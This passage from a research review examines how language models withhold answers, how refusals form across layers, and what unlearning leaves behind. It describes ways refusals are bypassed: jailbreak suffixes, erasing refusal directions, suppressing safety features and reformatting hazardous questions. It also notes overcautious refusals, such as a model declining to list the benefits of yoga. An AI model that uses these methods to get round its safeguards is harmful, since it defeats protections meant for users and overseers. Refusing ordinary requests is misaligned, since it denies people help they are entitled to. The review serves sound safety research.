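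However, many of the questions have no true answer for the probes to find. The models may have made up part of each reply while generating it, which would explain why hidden states from the jailbreak prompts themselves usually predicted the replies better than hidden states from the neutral sentence. A probe could also predict a stereotyped reply about IQ from a country's wealth or region, even if the model had stored no IQ figure.

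Shrivastava and Holtzman argue that the models use this information, because the probes' values also matched how the models ranked pairs of countries or occupations. But the researchers generally needed jailbreaks to get the rankings too. The experiments are better evidence that the model retains the information needed for an answer than that it computes the answer and suppresses it, because a neutral sentence doesn't require the model to compute the answer.

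### Politically censored facts

Some Chinese developers train their models to avoid certain political subjects. These models are a more natural test than ones that researchers have trained to keep a secret, and researchers can check their answers about censored history. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3 models often make false statements about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer the same questions correctly. The language of the question can also matter. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) reports that the model GLM-Z1 answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English but refused 18.8% of a set on the same topics in Chinese. These responses are enough to show, without examining the models' internals, that the models contain information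 that they often leave out of their answers.

Finding where they withhold it is harder. Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, argues that the models retain the facts in their hidden states but give them too little probability at the output. The study compares each of 31 true statements $t$ with several false alternatives $d_i$, given the same opening context $c$:

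$$\text{margin} = \log P(t \mid c) - \max_i \log P(d_i \mid c).$$

A positive margin means that the model assigns a higher probability to the true statement than to every alternative. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a positive margin for 14 of the 31 facts, including 8 of the 9 with neutral framing but only 1 of the 5 with provocative framing. Sanchez interprets the decline as suppression that grows with the intensity of the framing.

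That interpretation has serious problems. The model is a base model, so the usual safety training can't have caused the pattern, although censored text in its pretraining data might have. The facts also differ between framings. For Tiananmen, the neutral statement is that the government deployed the military against protesters, while the provocative one is that China censors discussion of the massacre. A model could have learned the first fact better than the second. The margin also adds up log-probabilities over whole sentences, which tends to penalize longer ones.

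Sanchez then trained a small correction that acts after the last layer. With it, the 8-billion-parameter model favored the true statement for at most 22.5% of held-out facts on average, compared with a stated baseline of 6.5%. But the uncorrected model had favored the true statement for 45% of the full set. The two baselines almost certainly come from different scoring methods, so some of the gain may only offset low scores caused by the method used to test the correction. The results are consistent with facts losing probability near the output, but they don't show that those facts had more probability earlier, because the study measured no intermediate layers.

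Frank trained linear probes on the intermediate layers of nine models, and they separated politically sensitive prompts from matched controls with 100% accuracy at every layer tested. In the one model where Frank checked, the probe did equally well when the labels were shuffled at random, because 48 prompts in a space of 4,096 dimensions are easy to separate however they are labeled. Perfect accuracy on this test is therefore not evidence that a model represents political sensitivity. In a fairer test, Frank trained the probe on five political subjects and tested it on a sixth. Accuracy at the best layer was 94% to 100%, against about 50% for shuffled labels. The models therefore represent political sensitivity in general, but this result doesn't show that they also represent the answers to sensitive questions.

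To test whether this recognition leads to censorship, Frank removed the direction that separates sensitive prompts from controls. Frank reports that three of four models then answered accurately, but accurate responses rose only from 15 to 17 of 32, and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4. These models were already answering many of the questions, so there were few withheld answers to recover.

The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but answered accurately only about 1% of the time. In 39% of its responses it described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Frank's explanation is that the direction also carries information about the topic, so removing it took away part of the question. Casademunt and colleagues found that other Qwen3 models sometimes answer such questions correctly, so Qwen3-8B's wrong answers don't show that the facts are gone.

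Models can also withhold an answer without refusing. On sensitive questions in Chinese, Qwen3-8B refused 25% of the time and two later Qwen models never refused. But an automated judge gave the later models' answers the highest possible rating for following the government's narrative. A study that looks for hidden answers only when models refuse would miss these cases. When models refuse, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) traces the refusal to a component in the middle layers that later attention heads amplify.

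### Visible answers that a model withholds

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, offer another check because the answer is often visible in the image. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) gave three such models the same images and questions with and without an instruction to be cautious and abstain when the evidence was unclear. In one example, Qwen3-VL normally answers "Yes" when asked whether there is a fork in the picture, but replies "Not visible" when given the instruction. On a general test of visual questions, the instruction raised Qwen3-VL's abstention rate from 0% to 32%.

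Gupta and Chakraborty attribute this to safety alignment, but only the prompt changes between the two conditions. As with the forbidden words discussed earlier, the experiment can't separate the effect of safety training from ordinary instruction-following.

To test whether the model still uses the image when it abstains, they blurred the image heavily and measured the change in a token's score at each layer:

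$$V_\ell = z_\ell^{\text{clear}} - z_\ell^{\text{blurred}}.$$

The score stayed sensitive to the image throughout the network, and they conclude that the visual evidence survives. But $z_\ell$ is the score of the first token the model produced. When the model abstains, that token begins the abstention, so a high $V_\ell$ means that the image affects the decision to abstain. It gives little evidence of whether "Yes" is still available as an answer. In two of the three models, the image's influence on abstentions also weakened in the deeper layers.

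The interventions are more informative. Gupta and Chakraborty computed a refusal direction from runs in which the model abstained and runs in which it answered, then subtracted it from the hidden states. The table shows how this changed the responses under the cautious instruction. VQA-v2 and GQA contain general questions about images, and POPE contains questions about whether particular objects are present.

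| Model and test | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, VQA-v2 | 63 → 81 | 32 → 9 | 5 → 10 |
| Qwen3-VL, GQA | 53 → 63 | 28 → 5 | 19 → 32 |
| Qwen3-VL, POPE | 41 → 68 | 56 → 1 | 3 → 33 |
| Phi-3-Vision, POPE | 55 → 85 | 36 → 10 | 9 → 5 |

On VQA-v2, most of the answers Qwen3-VL had withheld were apparently correct, which is hard to explain unless the visual information was still usable. On POPE, its correct answers rose by 27 points and its wrong ones by 30. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, so Qwen3-VL would have done about as well by guessing. Either the information wasn't there in those cases or the intervention damaged it. Phi-3-Vision did much better on POPE, so the result varies by model as well as by question.

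The intervention reduced abstention most at later layers, so Gupta and Chakraborty infer that late-layer states determine whether the model outputs what it has detected. This result comes closer than any other in these studies to showing late suppression. But the size of the intervention may explain part of the pattern. They subtracted the full difference between the average abstaining and answering states, which is probably larger in layers where the two kinds of run have already diverged. A change made close to the output also leaves fewer layers that could undo it. An intervention of equal size at every layer would be a fairer test of where in the model abstention is determined.

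## How a refusal forms across layers, and how it fails to form

A model also has to compute a refusal. It has to detect that a request is harmful, carry that information to the position where the response begins, and turn it into words such as "Sorry" or "I cannot". These steps happen at different depths, and if one fails, the model may answer a request that it would normally refuse.

### From a harmful request to "Sorry"

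Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, followed this process in models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. At each layer, they trained simple classifiers to tell malicious requests from normal ones, using the hidden state at the prompt's last position. Accuracy was close to chance on the token embeddings, approached 80% after the first layer and passed 95% a few layers later. Classifiers did about as well on base models as on aligned ones, so the researchers conclude that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining.

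Pretraining clearly teaches models something that separates the two sets of requests, but it may not be an ethical concept. The malicious requests came from published test sets, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones, so the classifiers could have relied on style or vocabulary. The chance-level accuracy on the embeddings doesn't rule this out, because in a chat format every prompt ends with the same token, whose embedding contains nothing about the request.

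Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, used a stricter comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with pairs of instructions that differed only in a few harmful words. They copied hidden states from the harmful version into a run of the harmless one and measured how far this restored the model's tendency to answer "Sorry" rather than "Sure". Information about the harmful words reached the markers at the end of the instruction around layer 10 and the last position of the prompt around layer 14. Later layers turned it into a refusal. So what Zhou and colleagues' classifiers detected at the last position in the first few layers was probably cruder than the information that causes a refusal.

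Zhou and colleagues also applied the logit lens to Llama-2-7B-Chat. In layers 16 to 24 of 32, malicious requests produced negative tokens such as "sorry", "unsafe" and "not", while normal requests produced positive ones such as "glad" and "good". The last layers turned these into the opening words of a refusal or an answer. The base model instead favored the same neutral tokens, such as "answer", for both kinds of request. Most studies of late suppression lack this comparison with a base model. However, training other than safety training could also have contributed to the difference. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) found that base models already contain late-layer distinctions between harmful and harmless requests, which post-training turns into refusal.

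To test whether this middle step matters for safety, Zhou and colleagues measured how consistently malicious requests produced the same tokens at that step. A score of 1 would mean that every request produced the same top five tokens. Across seven chat models, the score correlated at −0.516 with how often the model complied with plain malicious requests, and at −0.810 with how often it complied with jailbreaks. With only seven models, the first correlation could easily be due to chance. The second mostly reflects a difference between two groups. The three Llama models had the highest scores and complied with fewer than 5% of jailbreaks, whereas the four Vicuna and Mistral models complied with 48% to 73%. Within each group, models with higher scores did not comply with fewer jailbreaks.

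### The refusal direction

The best-known description of refusal inside a model uses a single vector. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones, and subtracted the average hidden states:

$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h_\ell(x).$$

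Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, at a position after the end of the request. These models refuse nearly all the harmful requests, so $r_\ell$ is in practice the difference between refused and answered prompts. The researchers computed a vector for every layer and several positions, and kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of prompts.

They did this for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction from the residual stream sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. In one example, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because they could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Erasing the direction changed scores on three general benchmarks by at most 1.5 points in the largest model of each family, though scores on a truthfulness test fell by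 1.0 to 3.5 points. The models complied without relearning anything, so they must have kept the ability to answer the requests they had refused.

The direction's meaning is less clear. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, and comparing harmful with harmless requests can't separate these possibilities. Later work suggests that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. According to *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety study, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted a harmfulness direction at the instruction itself and a refusal direction just after it, and showed by intervention that the two have separate effects. *HARC* (2026) compared such directions layer by layer in Llama-3.1-8B and found that they were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in layers 20 to 28. This is consistent with the model first representing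 a request as harmful and then turning that into a decision to refuse, but similarity between directions doesn't show that one causes the other.

### How jailbreaks interrupt the process

If models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, a jailbreak could prevent the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Zhou and colleagues tested this with three kinds of jailbreak. Within a few layers, their classifiers distinguished jailbreaks, plain malicious requests and normal requests with over 95% accuracy. In the middle layers, however, the jailbreaks produced an unclear mixture of tokens, or even positive ones such as "Sure". They conclude that jailbreaks leave the early recognition intact but break its link to the negative tokens.

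The classifier result is weaker evidence than it appears, because a classifier with a separate label for jailbreaks can identify them by their unusual form, whether or not the model represents the request as harmful. A better test would be to train the classifier only on plain malicious and normal requests, then check which label it gives to jailbreaks.

An intervention on plain malicious requests supports the conclusion better. Zhou and colleagues replaced a hidden state late in the middle layers with one from a harmless request, but only while the model produced its first token. Llama-3-8B's compliance rose from 0.2% to 23.6%, and Vicuna-7B's from 11.4% to 78.8%. The earlier layers had processed the malicious request as usual, so recognition there wasn't enough to ensure a refusal. Llama-2-7B hardly changed (from 0% to 1.7%), so this step is more fragile in some models than in others. The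 lasting effect of a change to one token also fits the view, discussed in a later section, that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response.

*SafeDepth* (2026) studies models that skip some layers to save computation. It found that a probe at layer 16 could detect harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.946. Yet for 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the model gave a harmful answer even though its hidden state at layer 20 already indicated danger. Skipping a single later layer could also turn a refusal into compliance, so whether the model refuses still depends on later layers after the danger is detectable.

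A refusal can fail to form in the later steps. Arditi and colleagues studied one jailbreak on one small model, Qwen 1.8B, in which an optimized string of text follows the request. Harmful requests normally produced a hidden state that pointed strongly along the refusal direction, even when followed by random text as long as the string. With the optimized string, the hidden state looked much like that of a harmless request. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction had shifted their attention from the request to the string. In this case the refusal never started, rather than being overridden, because these heads no longer received the information they needed.

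Other prompts seem to disrupt refusal later. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of seven open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They then altered harmful prompts in 16 ways and checked which layers' probes still detected them. When innocuous text came before the harmful part, detection in models such as Llama-3.1-8B remained high in the early layers and fell sharply in the deeper ones. When the added text came afterward, detection mostly failed in the middle layers. No layer's probe reliably detected harmful prompts under every kind of change. Liu and colleagues call the pattern a "recognition–enforcement gap", in which the model encodes the danger but its late layers weaken or override that signal.

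Some of this evidence may have a simpler explanation. Liu and colleagues trained the probes on descriptions of sexually explicit images and of ordinary scenes at home, so a late-layer probe may miss an altered prompt simply because the alteration is unfamiliar. They also found that the hidden states of original and reworded prompts became much less similar in the last few layers of Qwen2.5-7B, and they interpret this as the point where the model overrides refusal. But the last layers mostly encode the next token. If one prompt leads to "Sorry" and the other to "Sure", their hidden states have to diverge there, whichever layers determined the response. The researchers caution that their probes measure whether the model's states are separable, not whether the model uses the difference.

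Further training can also disrupt refusal at more than one point. Leong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two kinds of harmful data, and both versions then complied with most harmful requests. In one version, the harmfulness signal was clear in the middle layers but much weaker above layer 19. In the other, the signal was almost the same as in the original model at every layer, so the failure must have been in how the model used it.

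### Suppressed safety features

Most methods for studying refusal look at what is active in the network. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, looked instead for features that ought to be active on a harmful prompt and aren't. They used transcoders, which approximate each MLP block with a large number of features, about 99% of them inactive on any one prompt. A feature has an encoder vector $e$, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector $d$, which it adds to the residual stream. When the decoder of an earlier feature $s$ points away from the encoder of a later feature $f$, activating $s$ makes $f$ less active. The total suppression of $f$ is

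$$\gamma_f = \sum_{s} |d_s \cdot e_f|\,\bar{a}_s,$$

where the sum covers the active features that oppose $f$, and $\bar{a}_s$ is the average activation of $s$ over the prompt. A feature may thus be inactive because nothing in the prompt calls for it, or because other features are holding it down.

Swain and Dutta selected 50 candidate safety features in each of five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 78% to 100% of the candidates turned at least one refusal into compliance when set to zero. Setting the most influential feature to zero reversed 82.5% of the refusals they tested it on. Some of these features may do little more than promote the wording of a refusal. In Qwen3-8B, all the candidates were in the last seven layers, and about half were in the last layer.

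They then compared requests that the models refused with rewordings that the models answered. Of the 30 features they report for three instruction-tuned models, 20 were less active on the rewordings, and suppression increased for 19 of those 20. In Qwen3-8B, one feature's activation fell from 44.1 to 19.9 while its suppression more than tripled.

These numbers are consistent with jailbreaks suppressing safety features but don't establish it. The activations are averages over the whole prompt, so adding a harmless story around a request would lower the average even if the feature responded to the harmful words as before. The formula also counts only the features that oppose $f$, but $f$ could just as well have weakened because fewer features promoted it.

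A direct intervention avoids both problems. Swain and Dutta kept the refused prompt unchanged and strengthened the features that suppress a given safety feature. At the highest strength they tried, the safety feature's activation fell by 42% on average and 29% of refusals turned into compliance, compared with 5% when they strengthened random features from the same layers. So more suppression can be enough to prevent a refusal. But when they weakened the suppressors on a successful jailbreak, or restored the safety feature to its earlier level, the model rarely refused again, so the jailbreaks must have changed more than that one feature.

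### The same question in two formats

Changing a question's format can stop a refusal from forming, even without a jailbreak. Epifantsev and colleagues gave two models 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Llama-3.1-8B almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even for questions it usually refused in open-ended form. It chose the correct option about as often on those questions as on ones it never refused. The model could therefore use some of the knowledge it withheld, although recognizing the right option is easier than producing the answer unaided.

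| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: layers where the correct letter emerges | 15–18 | 22–25 |
| Open-ended: layers where the refusal builds up | 11–25 | 16–35 |
| Similarity to the refusal direction, multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 | near 0 |
| Similarity to the refusal direction, open-ended | 0.11–0.12 | near 0 |

(The Llama similarities are for questions that it refused most of the time in open-ended form.)

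In multiple-choice form, the probability of the refusal token stayed near zero at every layer. Most of this effect came from the instruction to reply with a single letter, which makes every other opening word less likely, including the "I" of "I cannot". In Llama, the refusal token had a probability of about 0.5 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, and the options were present in both cases. The low probability alone therefore doesn't show that the multiple-choice format disables anything related to safety.

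The refusal direction is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on one opening word. Llama's hidden states were about a third as similar to it when the questions were multiple-choice as when they were open-ended, and the multiple-choice value was close to that for harmless prompts (0.03). The open-ended questions scored far below a set of plainly harmful requests (0.34), so the refusals they produced were probably not very firm. Some of the drop may be due to the format and unrelated to harm, which could be checked by measuring how much the format changes the similarity for harmless questions.

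Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing a letter competes with refusing. Their main evidence is the head ablation from an earlier section, in which removing ten heads that promote answer letters made a refusal slightly more likely in Llama. But those heads are in roughly the last eight layers, while the refusal begins to build at layer 11 in open-ended form. In multiple-choice form it never begins, so something must have prevented it long before those heads act. Removing them lowers the letters' scores, and some of the freed probability would go to other likely openings, including a refusal, even without any earlier competition.

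The evidence from Qwen3-8B is weaker still. This model seldom refused even the open-ended questions, so the comparison had only 67 refused questions. The similarities pointed the same way as in Llama but were all close to zero, and removing the answer heads did not restore refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues therefore limit their causal claim to Llama.

Here the wording of a prompt masks a refusal that the model could give, much as the refusals in the previous section masked an answer it could give. Both kinds of masking, bypass and late suppression, apply to refusals too. The multiple-choice questions look like bypass, because the weights that produce a refusal are intact but the prompt doesn't trigger them. If Liu and colleagues are right about the late layers, some of their altered prompts would come closer to late suppression, though the study tracked a harmfulness signal and not a refusal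 that had already formed. A model that gives a harmful answer has therefore not necessarily lost its safety training.

### One direction or many

Arditi and colleagues' title suggests that refusal lies in one direction, while Swain and Dutta conclude that many features share it. The two findings are compatible, because many components can write to the same direction. Suppose that five components each add 1 to the refusal direction, and that the model refuses when the total is above some threshold. Erasing the direction removes all five contributions at once, so the model never refuses. The effect of removing a single component depends on the threshold:

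| Threshold | Total after losing one component | Total after losing three | After restoring one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4: refuses | 2: complies | 3: refuses |
| 4.5 | 4: complies | 2: complies | 3: complies |

With the lower threshold, refusal is redundant, since the model can lose any two components and still refuse. With the higher one, refusal is spread over the components but not redundant, because each is necessary. Swain and Dutta's results look more like the second case, since removing one feature often ended a refusal and restoring one feature after a jailbreak rarely brought it back.

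Better evidence of redundancy comes from *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), which used two methods to select the 1% of neurons most relevant to refusal in each of four models. The two selections shared only 3% to 6% of their neurons, but editing either set was enough to make a model refuse. Still, the original model may not use every small set of neurons that can produce a refusal. It may simply be easy to add refusal to a language model in many places.

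Other studies found more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), as described in *Minionese*, found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted separate directions for different kinds of refusal. Adding any of these made models refuse about equally often, according to *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026), and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal.

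Khindkar and Povarova compared two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, one for harmful requests and one for questions about the model itself, such as what its hidden instructions are. The directions for the two kinds were about 75 degrees apart. Turning off the features linked to refusing harmful requests lowered those refusals from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Turning off the features linked to refusing questions about the model lowered those refusals from 100% to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests stayed at 95%. In a separate test, they added the usual refusal direction to prompts about the model. It still refused, but used about four times as many words like "harmful" and "illegal". The usual refusal direction therefore seems to combine several things, including which kind of request the model has detected and how it words the reply. But they used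 only 10 prompts per category to find the directions and 10 to 20 to test them, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

In at least one newer model, no single direction controls refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons in writing before it answers. Removing the direction found at the end of the prompt reversed only 4% of refusals on new requests, and removing one found at the end of the written reasoning reversed none. A third direction, averaged over the reasoning, ended 88% of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent. The refusal may form partly during the reasoning, so a measurement taken at the end of the prompt, as in most of the studies above, could miss much of it.

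## What unlearning leaves in the hidden layers

Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge behind a model's answers, whereas refusal training only has to change the answers. If unlearning usually masks that knowledge instead, refusal training is unlikely to erase anything. Studies of unlearning often use three benchmarks. TOFU consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, MUSE uses news articles and books, and WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

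### The objectives and the layers they act on

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. It lowers the probability of the answers in the forget set $F$ by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

This loss has no lower limit, so training keeps pushing an answer down long after the model has stopped giving it, and the model's other abilities suffer. Gradient difference counters the damage with ordinary training on the retain set $R$:

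$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in R}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats each forgotten answer as a dispreferred response that has no preferred partner. Apart from a constant factor, its loss is the DPO loss without the term for $y_+$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

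At the start, NPO pushes an answer down as hard as gradient ascent does, but the push weakens as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the push has 77% of its original strength once the answer is 100 times less likely, and 40% once it is a million times less likely. Researchers usually add a retain term to NPO as well.

Representation misdirection (RMU) ignores the output. It pushes the residual stream at one chosen layer $\ell$ toward a fixed random vector when the text concerns the unwanted subject, and holds it in place otherwise:

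$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\big\lVert h_\ell(x) - c\,u\big\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\big\lVert h_\ell(x) - h_\ell^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $u$ is a random direction, $c$ sets the length of the target vector, and $h_\ell^{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the hidden state of the original model.

| Method | Where the loss applies | Layers it can change | Residue one would expect |
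|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | output | all | most of the old weights if training stops early, general damage if it doesn't |
| Gradient difference | output | all | the answer at intermediate layers, outscored or canceled later |
| NPO | output | all | the same, probably with a smaller overall change |
| RMU | layer $\ell$ | up to $\ell$ | later layers that could still produce the answer but no longer get a usable signal |

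The three output-level methods should tend toward late suppression and RMU toward bypass. RMU may also remove less information than it seems to. If it mostly adds the same large vector to every hidden state for text on the unwanted subject, the original information is still there, and a classifier trained on the shifted states can learn to ignore the shift.

Late suppression is possible only if the answer exists before the last layers. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TULIP* with two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. One was fine-tuned on all of TOFU. The other, the reference, was fine-tuned only on the part to be retained and never taught the rest. They copied a single hidden state from the first model into the reference and let the reference finish the computation. The reference predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly on its own, since many words in an answer are easy to guess,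 and all of them with the copied state.

A copy made at the last layer would succeed almost by definition, so the earliest layer from which copying always works is more informative. That layer varied widely from token to token. Many answers were therefore complete before the end of the network, and layers that had never been trained on the facts could still turn those answers into words. Kim and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method that acts at one fixed layer can't suit every answer.

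*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared the same model's hidden states before and after unlearning. They stayed very similar through about the first two-thirds of the layers, though slightly less so for Chinese, and then diverged sharply. This pattern would be expected if unlearning left the knowledge in the earlier layers, but it's weak evidence that the knowledge survived. The last layers have to diverge if the output changes, and a hidden state can stay very similar overall while losing the small component that carried one fact.

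### A text-generating decoder for each layer

The most direct way to recover forgotten answers from the layers is to train a decoder to write them. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) froze each unlearned model and trained a separate decoder on the hidden states of every layer. Each decoder started as a copy of the model's output matrix. The researchers trained it to write the answers to 80% of the forget set and tested it on the other 20%. Earlier work had mostly used linear probes on multiple-choice questions, where a model can fail by confusing the four options even if its hidden states would support a written answer.

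They used Llama-3.2-1B for TOFU, Llama 2 7B for the news part of MUSE, and Zephyr-7B for the biology part of WMDP. They rewrote the WMDP biology questions to require written answers. The study plots recovery by layer as curves and gives no numbers for individual layers, but the overall pattern is clear enough to compare with the outputs.

| Test | At the output, before → after unlearning | From the hidden layers |
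|---|---|---|
| TOFU questions | 26.7 → 15.6–22.4 | above the output for almost all methods |
| MUSE, continuing an article | 56.3 → 0.0–22.5 | considerable overlap with the real text at several layers |
| MUSE questions | 63.7 → 38.7–53.4 | above the output in the final layers, for all standard methods |
| WMDP questions | near zero after gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO | substantial for all three |

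(SimNPO is a version of NPO that needs no reference model. The ranges cover the existing methods, and each test has its own scale.)

In one example, the forgotten answer was the year 2005. The model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder at its layer 28 produced 2005. The contrast between tests was sharpest for RMU. It scored 31.2% on WMDP's original multiple-choice questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing and well below NPO's 42.5%, but the decoders recovered much more from the RMU model than that score suggests.

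Two of the four tests, TOFU and the MUSE questions, are poor evidence of hidden knowledge. Unlearning lowered the output score only partly on these tests, so one would expect to find answers in the layers too. Continuing articles and answering WMDP questions are better tests, since several methods brought the output score close to zero.

The decoders could also have supplied some of the content. For Llama 2 7B, each one has about 131 million weights and is trained on the forgotten material. The TOFU forget set has 400 questions about 20 authors. Reisizadeh and colleagues split it by question, not by author, so a typical author would have about 16 questions in the training set and 4 in the test set. A decoder that learns an author's birthplace and genre from the 16 can guess some of the other 4 answers. It can't learn an unrelated date this way, so the example with the year is more convincing.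 But a decoder trained on news questions will also learn to answer "what year" with a recent year, so a single correct year is weak evidence.

Running the decoders on a model that was never taught the facts would show how much the decoders themselves contribute, because anything they recovered would have to come from their own training or from general knowledge. The study compares unlearned models with the original model but does not report this test. That baseline may well be high, since Kim and colleagues' never-taught model predicted 61% of answer tokens.

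The study also has a theorem about why clean outputs don't imply clean hidden states. Let $S$ be the sensitive content, $R$ the final hidden state, $C$ the context and $Z$ the next token, and suppose that $S$ shifts $R$ along one direction $v$ by an amount $\mu_S$. If the output matrix $W$ maps $v$ to nearly the same number for every token, then moving along $v$ adds nearly the same amount to every score, and the softmax cancels it. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest deviation from that common number. With Gaussian noise of variance $\tau^2$ along $v$, the theorem states

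$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac12 \log\!\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z\mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, and $N(\mu_S)$ measures how widely $\mu_S$ spreads. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the output reveals nothing about $S$ beyond what the context does, however much the hidden state contains.

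The theorem's assumptions conflict if taken literally. The noise has to be independent of the context, but the study defines the hidden state as a fixed function of the context, which leaves no room for such noise. Hiding something from the output doesn't require these assumptions, because anything written along a direction that the output matrix ignores has no effect on the output. This shows only that hiding is possible at the final matrix. Whether NPO or any other method works this way is an empirical question.

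Song, Liu and colleagues (*Measure, Don't Optimize*, 2026) audited 398 unlearned TOFU models, using as a reference a model that was never taught about the forgotten authors. They asked questions that pointed to a forgotten author without naming them, and kept only those where the unlearned model didn't produce the name. They then checked whether a piece of the name was among the Jacobian lens's top ten tokens at middle and late layers. Their score is 0 if a piece of the name appears there as often as in the reference model, and 1 if it appears as often as in the original model.

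The median score was 0.69, and 73% of the models were significantly above the reference. Training a model to reply that it doesn't know left the name fully accessible in one version (a median of 1.00). The median was 0.62 for gradient difference, 0.88 for RMU and 0.00 for NPO. Other tests of this contrast are in the next section. The audit is better evidence of residue than the decoder study because it doesn't use a trained decoder, which could supply the name itself. But it detects only the author's name, not the forgotten facts about the author, and a low score doesn't rule out information in a form the lens misses.

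### Hiding and removal in readable weights

In a large model, researchers have to infer from such tests what unlearning did to the weights. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks small enough to inspect directly. Each network has two layers and learns to recognize whether an input satisfies a logical formula, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true, or variables 0, 3, 7 and 9 are all true". Some first-layer neurons have large positive weights on the variables of one clause, so researchers can read the clause from the weights. Other neurons suppress false positives. A network has forgotten a clause when it no longer recognizes inputs that satisfy only that clause.

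The researchers compared three methods. Gradient ascent works as described above. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the target clause, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network, with random starting weights, to imitate the original on examples that don't involve the clause. They tuned all three methods so that the network no longer recognized the target clause but still recognized the others.

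| Method | Change in the clause's weights, positive neurons | Change in the clause's weights, negative neurons | Clause returned after retraining on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.002 | in 46% of runs |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 0.017 | in 83% of runs |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0.989 | never |

(The change is a cosine distance, which is 0 for weights that point the same way and 1 for unrelated ones. The clauses here share no variables.)

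Gradient ascent leaves the pattern that encodes the clause essentially untouched, but the network can still fail to recognize the clause. In an invented example, a neuron gives each of a clause's four variables a weight of 1 and responds when the total exceeds 3.5. An input with all four variables true reaches 4. If training lowers each weight to 0.85, the same input reaches only 3.4 and the neuron does not respond, although the weights point in the same direction as before. Training can therefore mask a computation by leaving its encoding intact but slightly too weak to have an effect.

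For distillation, a distance near 1 doesn't prove that the clause is gone, because a network with new random starting weights would probably encode even the clauses it knows in different neurons. The retraining results are stronger evidence. When Kodama and colleagues retrained the networks on the forgotten clause itself, it came back after every method, but it took longest after distillation (a median of 17 rounds, compared with 7 for gradient ascent and 10 for the task vector). Training only on *other* clauses never brought it back after distillation, as one would expect if the network had never learned it.

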